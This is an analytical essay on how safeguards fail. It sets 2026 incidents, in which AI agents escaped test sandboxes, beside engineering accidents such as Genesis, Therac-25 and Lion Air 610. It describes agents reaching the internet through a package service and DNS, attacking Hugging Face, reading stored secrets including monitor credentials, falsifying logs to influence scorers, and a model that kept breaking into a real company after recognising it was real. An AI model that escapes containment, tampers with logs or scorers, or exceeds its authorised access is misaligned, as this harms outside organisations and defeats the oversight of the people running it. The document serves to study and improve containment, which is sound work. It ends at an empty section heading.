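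The rebuild erased the message board only as a side effect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the existence of the board and the significance of the messages were not apparent to the leaders responsible for the response. A team had seen the messages in May and responders had identified the board on 27 June, but the information the company needed had not reached the people deciding what to do.

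OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The repair had closed the known routes, but sandboxes could still reach the service and the service could still reach the internet, which had made those routes possible. Agents escaped again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. Three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through it on 6 July could have served as a warning. Before the restart, staff needed to test whether a sandbox could reach the internet by any route, including ones nobody had used yet.

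The attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI detected anything further. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents had regained internet access, and it concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

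Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A single store of secrets had linked the monitor to the systems it was watching. OpenAI's 30-minute halt rule, adopted in August, would have required a stop about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

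Stopping the models everywhere took longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models by 23 July, then found another copy still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

### Single point or chain of failures

The package service was a single point of failure in preventing unauthorised internet access. Agents reached the internet through it on 8 July, a day before any of them gained full control of a virtual machine, so stronger virtual machines would not have contained them. On 9 July, an agent that had taken over its virtual machine tried to connect to the internet directly. The firewall blocked it, and the agent then connected through the package service.

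The breach of Hugging Face required a longer chain of failures. The agents needed the route out, the exposed passwords, the flaws in Hugging Face's software and several days in which nobody stopped them. Removing any one of these would probably have prevented this particular attack or made it much smaller.

The table sets out assumptions that the incident proved wrong. They are inferred from OpenAI's account, as are the checks beside them.

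| Safeguard | False assumption | Check that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on direct internet access | The package service would only fetch packages | Try to reach an outside test address through every permitted service |
| Separate sandboxes | Agents could not communicate through a shared service | Leave a harmless marker from one sandbox and look for it from another |
| Shared low-level credential | Nobody could turn it into an administrator's | Raise an alert for each new administrator account |
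| On-call review | Staff would recognise an escape during a hacking test | Hold a drill with a staged escape |
| Monitoring of the models' reasoning | These evaluations could do without it | List the runs that no monitor covers |

To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had also removed several layers of protection in one decision. It ran the tests without the filters, system prompts and automatic reviewer that it uses in its products. Leaving out the filters made sense because they would have blocked the hacking that the test was meant to measure. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and alerts staff would not have affected the score. OpenAI already used such monitors on much of its other work, but not on these evaluations.

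OpenAI says its production setup can reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both claims come from experiments OpenAI ran afterwards. The company had also used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching this type of behaviour, so they might have done less well against an attack that nobody had studied.

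### Where the accounts differ

The technical report presents the attack mainly as an attempt to find the test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the automated scorer. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce correct answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's shorter post, published the same day, comes close to this view. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the attack as an effort to cover up the cheating.

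If agents are only trying to get answers, keeping the answers out of reach gives them less reason to attack the sandbox. Agents that are trying to influence their scores also have a reason to attack scorers and logs, wherever those are.

The accounts also seem to conflict on whether agents succeeded in altering the logs. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined, for instance by making it look as though they had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately use. The two documents don't resolve this, but both statements could be true if the investigators and the monitors relied on different records, or if a complete log can still give a misleading picture of what a command did.

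OpenAI calls the incident a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra calls securing test environments alone a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will still look for holes if their motives stay the same.

The outside review also has limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material. One of those agents had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators report no important redactions beyond those they mark. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version of the review on the forum LessWrong, called instead for access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport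 accidents.

Their terms also excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident. The account of the 27 June alert and the decisions that followed therefore comes from OpenAI, though advisers it hired, including the security firm CrowdStrike, may have checked some of it. The account is unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it more believable, but a reader can't tell whether it is complete.

### What OpenAI changed

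On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, required micro virtual machines for all work in that research environment, and initially denied all outbound network access. It also cut the environment off from the package service, which it later removed entirely. OpenAI then reviewed each type of work to decide whether it could restart.

Removing the service closed the route that agents had used in July. Micro virtual machines limit the damage when an agent takes over its sandbox, but alone they wouldn't have stopped the 19 July intrusion, which used a publicly known kernel flaw to break out of the container that held the package service. OpenAI therefore also plans to isolate, restrict or replace supporting services.

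The August plan also puts one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the cluster, and aims to stop compromised machines from changing their own limits. It adds continuous testing of these rules. The stated aim is that a single compromise of a workload or supporting service should not give access to the internet or other internal networks, which is close to the single-failure criterion for nuclear plants. The plan still allows some research work to fetch live web pages in approved cases, so those cases still involve a permitted service with internet access.

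Monitoring has the clearest running cost. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that it adds 20 per cent to the computing needed for aspects of training. If the monitored models used half of a company's computing power, total use would rise by 10 per cent. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

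### The escape of 20 September

Two months after the first repairs, an agent in a training run escaped containment again. It was trying to identify the author of a blog post, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. When its search tool returned unrelated results, it began testing the network. The web proxy blocked its direct request, but the agent then found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through the Domain Name System (DNS), according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

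DNS translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. When a DNS server doesn't have an address, it queries other servers, possibly on the internet. Like the package service, it makes requests on behalf of its users. The repairs had removed one such service but left DNS in place, and OpenAI's filtering of DNS requests had a gap.

OpenAI's aim for August referred to a single compromise, but it isn't clear that anything was compromised here, because the DNS server apparently did what its settings allowed. An aim that covered any single fault, including a wrong setting, would have matched the danger better.

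Detection was much faster than in July, when the agents had internet access for eleven and a half days before the alert that exposed them. This time, an alert came within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed. Business Standard reports that this caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped, and that staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the alert was acknowledged. If staff take the absence of an automatic stop as a sign that nothing is wrong, a failed shutdown also weakens the human check meant to back it up.

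The harm was small. After a successful trial question, the agent sent 18 more, and it never identified the author. But OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the run was safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, judges that the earlier upgrades were insufficient. This judgment is fair for prevention and for stopping the run, but less fair for detection.

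OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented this escape. It also had teams of AI agents attack its defences, with code and hints from researchers. The agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet, using unknown software flaws and wrong settings. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines among the findings. Training resumed on 1 October, after repairs and an 11-day pause. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker claim than saying there is no route.

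One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. Its developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Several programs that handle web traffic include Brotli, so layers that look separate on a diagram may have had the same flaw.

Faults elsewhere in a system can also create demands on the containment. Missing files prompted the first attempts to get out in May, and a poor search tool prompted the one in September. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) describes another case, in which a model wrote its own network code to look for a way to the internet after its sandbox's proxy had failed. A proxy that fails closed is still the right design, but an agent may start testing the other barriers when the proxy fails. Pausing the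 agent whenever one of its tools breaks would avoid some of these demands.

The monitor needs the same scrutiny, since it was the layer that worked best in September. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

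## Safeguards installed or configured wrongly

OpenAI's agents had to find a way out of their sandboxes, but Anthropic discovered that same summer that some of its test environments had been open to the internet all along. Anthropic's was an installation error, in which someone mounts, connects, calibrates or configures a sound component wrongly.

Such errors easily become latent failures, because most safeguards do not act until they are needed. A technician may mount a sensor upside down or wire a stop button to the neighbouring robot. A workshop may calibrate its sensors with an inaccurate instrument, giving them all the same error. An engineer may leave a firewall in a trial mode that records forbidden traffic but lets it through. When one company hands a system over to another, each may think that the other has closed the network. None of these errors disrupts everyday work. Ayres, Bustami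 and Adam argue in *Commissioning Risk Drift* that many safety-critical failures begin during commissioning, when staff install and test a system before handover, but appear only later, in normal operation.

### Genesis

NASA's Genesis probe collected particles from the solar wind and returned them to Earth in a capsule on 8 September 2004. The capsule's parachutes depended on gravity switches, each containing a small mass held back by a spring. As the atmosphere slowed the capsule, the mass should have compressed the spring and closed a circuit, starting a timer that would fire the charges to release the first parachute. But the switches faced the wrong way, so the masses could not compress the springs. The capsule hit the Utah desert at 193 miles per hour (311 kilometres per hour).

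The technicians had followed the drawing, but NASA's *Genesis Mishap Investigation Board Report* found that it showed the switches upside down compared with the plan for Stardust, an earlier probe whose design Genesis had borrowed. The capsule had two avionics units so that one could take over from the other, but both were built to this drawing. *Investigators Find Preliminary Cause of Genesis Crash* (2004) reports that four switches were reversed across the primary and backup systems.

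A centrifuge test, which spins the unit to imitate the deceleration, would have exposed the mistake. Stardust's engineers had run one. The Genesis team planned to do the same but decided to compare the Genesis and Stardust drawings instead. The electrical engineer who compared them lacked the background to review complex mechanical drawings, and he missed the inversion.

Managers had little chance of noticing the change. Nobody filed the change request that would have prompted a closer look, and the change appeared in two reviews as a single bullet point, which ended "moved to unit test; separate test not required". The unit test checked only that the circuit conducted, not which way a switch faced. According to NASA's lessons learned from the accident, managers believed a "quick-lift" test had adequately replaced the centrifuge.

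Later reviews were too shallow to find the error. The main design review of the avionics unit took four hours, and an outside review team had three days. Several systems engineers might have been responsible for the switches, but each thought someone else was.

The reviewers also all trusted the circuit because they believed it was a "heritage" design, already proven on another spacecraft. More reviewers with the same belief would have added little protection. ASK Magazine (2013), a NASA publication, quotes a warning that "I don't have to test because it's heritage" is a dangerous thing to say.

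### Redundancy from a single drawing

The earlier formulas for redundant channels assume that every channel works at the start. Suppose instead that there is a probability q that a mistake in the drawing makes a channel useless from the first day, in a way that routine tests don't reveal. If both channels in a 1-out-of-2 pair follow the same drawing, their average probability of failure on demand is about

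q + (LT)²/3.

With L = 0.02 a year and T = 1 year, as before, and q = 0.02, this comes to about 0.0201, which is 150 times the figure for a pair that starts in working order. Adding more channels would barely help, as with other shared causes.

If two teams prepared separate drawings and made mistakes independently, the result would be about

q² + qLT + (LT)²/3 = 0.0004 + 0.0004 + 0.00013 ≈ 0.0009.

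The first term covers mistakes in both drawings, and the second covers a mistake in one drawing and a later failure of the other channel. Two teams may still make the same mistake, as with separately written programs, so 0.0009 is optimistic.

Software companies usually create sandboxes from a template. If one line of the template permits outgoing traffic, every sandbox made from it will permit it too. One tested template is better than 50 sandboxes set up by hand, but it needs much more scrutiny than a single sandbox would.

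### Proton-M

On 2 July 2013, a Russian Proton-M rocket crashed after lift-off from Baikonur in Kazakhstan, destroying three navigation satellites. According to Interfax's *Incorrect installation of angular rate sensors behind July 2 Proton-M crash* (2013), the investigating commission blamed the manufacturer, Khrunichev, for incorrectly installing three yaw-axis angular rate sensors, which measure how fast the rocket is turning left or right.

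An upside-down rate sensor can be worse than a dead one, because it reports a left turn as a right turn and the rocket steers further left to correct it. In a simple model, the steering reduces an unwanted turning rate r₀ in proportion to what the sensor reports, with a strength k. After t seconds the rate is

sensor the right way up: r₀ × e^(−kt)

sensor upside down: r₀ × e^(kt).

If k is 1 per second and the rocket starts to turn at 0.1 degrees per second, correct steering reduces the rate almost to zero in five seconds. With the sensor upside down, the rate reaches about 15 degrees per second in the same time.

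Press reports differ on how much redundancy the rocket lost. FlightGlobal reported that three of its six angular sensors were upside down, while Advanced Television's *Proton disaster* (2013) said they were three of six yaw sensors. FlightGlobal's version suggests that every yaw sensor was wrong, in which case a vote among them would have been unanimous but wrong. Interfax mentions only three yaw sensors, which fits FlightGlobal's version better but doesn't settle the question.

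The commission also found that the existing ground checks could not have detected the error. This is probably because a rocket on the ground barely turns, so the sensor reads close to zero whichever way up it is installed. To check its orientation, somebody has to turn the unit and see whether the reading has the right sign.

It isn't clear why the sensors were installed upside down. AmericaSpace relayed a report that each sensor had an arrow that should have pointed to the top of the rocket, and that an inexperienced technician had apparently installed them without anyone else visually checking the work. Alexander Lopatin, deputy head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, left open whether the installer or the drawing was at fault.

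*Proton failure* (Advanced Television, 2013) cites early unofficial reports that the Proton rocket's sensors had no foolproof way to ensure that they were installed the right way up. The deputy prime minister, Dmitry Rogozin, called the installation theory a "red herring" because the sensors were colour-coded, had different lengths and could not be inserted incorrectly (*Russia denies rocket crash cause*, Advanced Television, 2013). But SpaceNews reported a Roscosmos statement that several recovered sensors showed signs of forced assembly, consistent with mounting them 180 degrees from their correct position. Most plausibly, the design made wrong installation difficult and somebody forced the sensors in.

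### Lion Air 610

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, maintenance staff in Denpasar had replaced the plane's left angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high.

Investigators concluded that a Florida repair company, Xtra Aerospace, had most likely miscalibrated the sensor on the Lion Air plane. The company used an instrument with a switch for relative or absolute readings. The switch was a single point of failure because the "relative" setting could introduce an error into both of the sensor's internal measuring elements, and a final test with the same setting would not reveal it. The company had no written instructions for the instrument, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)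 had accepted the instrument without noticing that the instructions were missing. After the investigation, the FAA revoked the company's repair certificate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

The installation test in Denpasar should have caught the error, but investigators could not establish whether the test had succeeded. FlightGlobal's *Lion 737 Max inquiry uncertain over swapped sensor* reports that Boeing and US investigators repeated the test with a sensor deliberately misaligned by 33 degrees, and the sensor failed the test, as it should have. The method therefore seems sound, which suggests that somebody carried out the test incorrectly or mishandled its result.

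The faulty sensor sent data to MCAS, a function that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle of attack was too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Control alternated between the left and right computers with each flight, starting with the left one after power-up. On the first flight of that day, MCAS therefore relied on the faulty left sensor and pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

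A disagreement of 21 degrees between the two sensors would have been reason enough to switch MCAS off and leave the pilots in control, even though comparing the readings could not have shown which sensor was wrong. Genesis's backup had the same fault as its primary system, whereas this aircraft had a second sensor that MCAS did not use.

Boeing did not have to use both sensors because it rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which allows a probability of up to one in 100,000. A "hazardous" rating would have lowered the limit to one in 10 million, and meeting that limit generally requires two sensors. Boeing's assessment assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about three seconds.

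The crew of the previous flight had faced the same fault and took 3 minutes 40 seconds to work out that they could solve it by switching off the electric trim that MCAS was using. Their flight in effect tested the new sensor and showed that it was faulty. But their report after landing didn't mention that they had switched off the trim or that the stall warning had been active. The maintenance staff therefore lacked two of the best clues to the fault, and the aircraft took off again the next morning.

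### The open path in Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It announced on 30 July 2026 that Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs, the earliest in April. All six used test environments from Irregular, an outside evaluation company.

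The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a secret on another machine in a fictional network. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the machines could reach the internet because of a misconfiguration, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew about it until the review in late July.

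| Model | Runs | Effect on real systems | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that it was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, and used one company's stolen credentials | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
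| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that it was real and stopped |

The network barrier was absent, but the prompt described it as present. This error weakened another safeguard, the models' safety training. A model trained not to attack real companies can apply that training only if it recognises that a company is real, and the prompt gave it a reason to think that none of them were. Mythos 5 reasoned early in its run that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet it saw was simulated.

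One wrong assumption about the network weakened almost every other safeguard. The companies' staff held this false belief too, so they had little reason to watch for real-world damage. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had left out the filters and monitoring that it uses in its products. Anthropic says its product safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, but that leaving them out is safe only if the environment is contained.

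Anthropic thinks that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in the exercise. An instruction to attack only certain addresses remains correct if the barrier fails, whereas "You have no internet access" becomes false and dangerous. But a model can still disregard a better prompt. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and continued anyway.

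Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This is not the barrier's failure rate, because Anthropic doesn't say how many runs had an open path. Four of the six also came from one exercise, whose fictional company shared its name with a real website. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated company, it found the real website. Other runs may have had the same open path but nothing that led the model to use it.

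Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure in the models. That fairly describes why the path was open, but it is less convincing as an account of Opus 4.7's decision to continue. Anthropic was also judging its own models, though it had begun arranging an outside review by METR.

### One supplier, three developers

EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that Irregular ran the environments in incidents disclosed by Meta and OpenAI, as well as in Anthropic's. OpenAI reported its incident on 4 August, and it was separate from the Hugging Face attack. An Irregular spokesperson attributed Meta's incident to the same problem as Anthropic's.

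The evidence of a shared cause is a little weaker for OpenAI. In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, Irregular says internet access was "unintentionally made available" in a few interactions with its environments. The models involved included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as well as Anthropic's. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) groups all three developers under one misconfigured environment, but the entry is an AI-generated summary. The same wrong setting may have caused all three incidents, or Irregular may have made similar mistakes in separate environments.

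In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular stressed that no model had escaped from a sandbox and that there were no "current open issues". Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) draws a similar contrast with the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. The difference matters for repair because closing an open path is much easier than finding unknown flaws, though it made no difference to the companies whose systems the models entered.

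Sharing a supplier can make it less likely that any developer has a misconfigured environment, but more likely that they all do at once. Suppose three developers each have a 5 per cent chance of using a misconfigured environment. If they build their environments independently, the chance that at least one is misconfigured is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, and the chance that all three are is 0.0125 per cent. If they all use one supplier's environment, both chances are 5 per cent, which makes it 400 times as likely that all three are misconfigured. Sharing also means that one developer's discovery can protect the others, provided the supplier warns them promptly.

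Another incident from the same period had a different cause. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, also reported on 4 August, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model's internet access in that test was intentional. The testers already knew the model could reach the internet, so they needed limits on what it could do there rather than a check for an open path.

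### How often installation is the cause

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 incidents involving control systems, mostly to show how simple precautions could have prevented them. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the share of incidents whose primary cause arose in each phase. The table adds the number of incidents each share implies and possible equivalents for an AI agent's action gate.

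| Phase | Share | Incidents | Possible equivalent for an action gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 | Nobody lists deletions through the API as dangerous |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 | The agent gets a new tool that the gate doesn't check |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 | A bug makes the gate approve very long commands |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 | Staff switch the gate off for a repair and forget to turn it on again |
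| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 | An engineer connects the gate to the test database instead of the live one |

Installation has the smallest share, at 6 per cent, but that is only two of the 34 incidents. Even if the 34 were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from under 1 per cent to about 20 per cent for installation, and from about 27 to 62 per cent for specification. The sample is also old. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) kept the analysis from its 1995 edition unchanged, although HSE considers the findings still valid.

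The figures also depend on how the analyst assigns a primary cause. Genesis would probably count as a design error because the technicians followed the drawing, and Lion Air 610 could count as a maintenance error. But in both cases, testing the installed parts could have caught the mistake. About 65 per cent of the primary causes in HSE's sample arose before normal operation began, so a thorough test at handover might find many errors that didn't start with the installation.

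### Parts that fit only one way

The best remedy is to make incorrect installation impossible. A connector with an off-centre pin, for example, can't go in upside down. Similarly, a program for starting sandboxes can omit any setting for open internet access, so an engineer who needs it has to use a different program and get approval. This is much safer than relying on everyone to remember to tick a box.

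Two of the accidents show the limits of making parts that fit only one way. The signs of forced assembly on the Proton-M suggest that a determined technician can still install such a part the wrong way. An engineer in a hurry can similarly edit the program that starts the sandboxes. And if the drawing is wrong, a part that fits only one way will be installed wrongly every time, which would have guaranteed the inversion on Genesis.

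### Independent inspection

An inspector needs to check the work against a different source from the one the installer used. Someone who compared the Genesis switches with the drawing would have approved them. The inspector should instead have used the direction in which the capsule would slow down to work out which way the switches had to face. At Xtra Aerospace, a second person using the same instrument on the same setting could also have missed the error.

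Reading the template is a weak way to inspect a sandbox, because a network can behave differently from its settings. The inspector also has to understand the subject, and a lack of that understanding was the problem with the comparison of the Genesis drawings. When a supplier provides the environment, the developer should do its own inspection, and the contract should name the person at each company who confirms that the network is closed. Otherwise each company may assume that the other has checked.

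### Acceptance tests

An acceptance test simulates a demand on the installed system and checks that the whole safeguard responds. Engineers would spin the Genesis unit, turn the Proton sensor, or move the aircraft's vane to a known angle, and check the computer's reading. For an action gate, staff could have an agent try to delete an empty database, then check that the gate blocks the deletion. They should use the agent's own account and tools, since the gate may treat an administrator's command differently.

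The test also has to fail when the fault is present. Boeing and the US investigators checked this for the aircraft by testing a sensor they knew was misaligned. The Genesis continuity test would have passed a switch installed in either direction, so it could not show whether the switch was the right way round. Before relying on a test, engineers should introduce the fault it is meant to find and check that the test detects it.

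Testing only a sample saves time but can miss individual mistakes. ACHR News' *Functional performance test sampling* discusses this for building controls, where programmers often copy the same code to many units. Sampling quickly finds an error in the shared code but can miss a single miswired sensor. Suppose a company tests ten of its 50 sandboxes. The first test will reveal an error in the template they share. But if an engineer has changed one sandbox by hand, the company has only a 20 per cent chance of finding it. If three have been changed, the chance of finding at least one is about 50 per cent. A building engineer may have to accept this risk because each test takes a person's time, but a script can test all 50 sandboxes in minutes.

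### Testing the barrier from inside before each run

Anthropic says that carefully validating all internet paths before the tests is one of the measures that could have exposed the problem sooner. The check should run from inside the sandbox, where the agent will start, and with the same credentials. A small program tries to reach an outside server that the company controls, first directly and then through each permitted service. If any attempt succeeds, the run doesn't start.

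The program also has to distinguish a sealed sandbox from a broken test. If the outside server is down, every connection attempt fails and the sandbox looks sealed even when it is open. A second computer that is allowed to use the internet should therefore contact the server at the same time. The run may start only if the second computer reaches the server and the sandbox doesn't. If the test crashes or doesn't finish, the program should block the run.

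Suppose a wrong setting leaves an open path in one run in 1,000, and the test detects 95 per cent of open paths. About 141 of 141,006 runs would then have an open path, and the test would stop all but about seven of them. Testing every run for ten seconds would take about 392 hours of machine time, spread over many machines, which is a small burden compared with the harm of breaking into three organisations.

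The remaining seven would probably not be spread at random. A test that never tries DNS will miss an open DNS route however often it is run, and DNS was the route OpenAI's agent found in September. Engineers should therefore add each newly discovered route to the test, and have someone other than the sandbox's designer decide which routes to try.

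## Faults that appear when safeguards are integrated or changed

A safeguard can pass its acceptance test and still fail after someone connects it to another system or changes the software around it. An integration fault is a failure caused by how components interact, even though each component works as specified.

Suppose the action gate in the running example can return "allow", "block" or "review", where "review" means that a command must wait for a person to check it. The agent's software was written when the gate returned only "allow" or "block", and it runs every command that the gate doesn't block. Both programs meet their own specifications, but commands that should wait for review run immediately.

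Two protective measures can also interfere with each other. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for a monitor that can stop an agent's work, tells companies using the API not to retry blocked work automatically. Programs often retry after an error because many errors are brief glitches, but a program that retries after every error could restart the work that the monitor had just stopped. Companies also have to subscribe to the safety alerts if they want their own staff to receive them. If nobody subscribes, the monitor can work as intended while the people responsible for the agent see only a failed request.

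Six safeguards form 15 pairs that might interact badly, and a seventh adds six more. Testing each safeguard alone misses all of these interactions. A reused component can also interact badly with its new system, as happened on Ariane 5, whose guidance software had worked on a rocket with a different trajectory.

### Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to give radiotherapy with either electrons or X-rays. Producing X-rays took an electron beam roughly 100 times as strong as the one for electron treatment. A turntable had to put a metal target and a filter in the path of this beam, or the patient would receive a huge overdose. The earlier Therac-20 had hardware interlocks and separate protective circuits to guard against this. AECL left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of which came from its older machines.

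*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive radiation overdoses in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three of the patients died from them. In Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. One part of the program acted on the correction but another did not detect it, so the machine combined the X-ray beam with the turntable position for electrons. The patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads of radiation instead of 180.

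The console showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and let the operator continue by pressing one key. She was used to minor malfunctions, so she pressed it, and the patient received a second dose. The treatment room had a camera and an intercom, but that day the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she could not see or hear that he was hurt.

The Therac-20 had the same software fault. At the University of Chicago, new students' typing errors had been blowing the machine's fuses and tripping its breakers, and a physicist there traced this to the same kind of edit. The hardware had shut the machine down every time, so nobody was hurt or had reason to suspect the program. Years of safe use with hardware interlocks were therefore no evidence that the software would be safe without them.

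A different fault caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington. The program stored a number to show whether it still had to check the turntable, and zero meant no check was needed. On each pass, the program added one to the number instead of setting it to a fixed value. The number occupied one byte, which returns to zero after 255, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. If an operator's key press had a 1 in 256 chance of coinciding with a skipped check, 100 trials would have had only about a 32 per cent chance of revealing the fault.

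AECL's 1983 safety analysis used a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident to the faults that could cause it. The analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them, and attributed computer failures to faulty hardware or random interference. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹ and the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. AECL had made the software a single point of failure by removing the interlocks, but the analysis could not show this because the tree did not include programming errors.

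AECL repeated the mistake after the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario. Its engineers could not reproduce the failure but suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position. They changed the design and claimed the change improved safety by a factor of at least 100,000. Four more overdoses followed. The eventual repairs included a hardware circuit that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

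### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) reports that Uber's engineers had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever their automated system was driving. The engineers said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the car's brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

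These were real integration problems, but the engineers solved them by removing a safeguard. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the encounter with its system switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 and hit the pedestrian at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results may be biased because Volvo was testing its own product, but even much worse results would have been better than the actual outcome.

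Uber's system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It also could not recognise a pedestrian away from a crossing.

The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second before responding. Uber had added this delay because false alarms were making its cars brake hard. The delay was supposed to let the system confirm the hazard or the operator take over. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded a warning and slowed the car gently.

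When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour (19.2 metres per second) and was about 23 metres from her. Immediate braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about

√(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 23) ≈ 6.8 metres per second,

or 15 miles per hour. This ignores the time that brakes take to reach full force. The car actually hit her at 39.

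That left the operator, who was watching a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The car had a camera facing her, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. The disabled brake, the delay and the smaller crew each made safety depend more on her. A review of any one of these changes might have found it acceptable by relying on protection that the other two had weakened. The NTSB identified her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors. After the crash, Uber found a way to keep Volvo's braking switched on, removed the delay and went back to two operators.

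### The CrowdStrike update

A safeguard can also cause harm itself. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks. On 19 July 2024, the company released an update that crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis found that one part of the program was designed to receive 21 values for a certain kind of detection rule, while another part supplied only 20. Earlier rules had ignored the last value, so the mismatch caused no failures for months, until this update used that value. The program that checked updates before release was also written for 21 values, so it did not catch the mismatch.

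CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But many affected computers crashed each time they started before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

### OpenAI's monitors in October 2026

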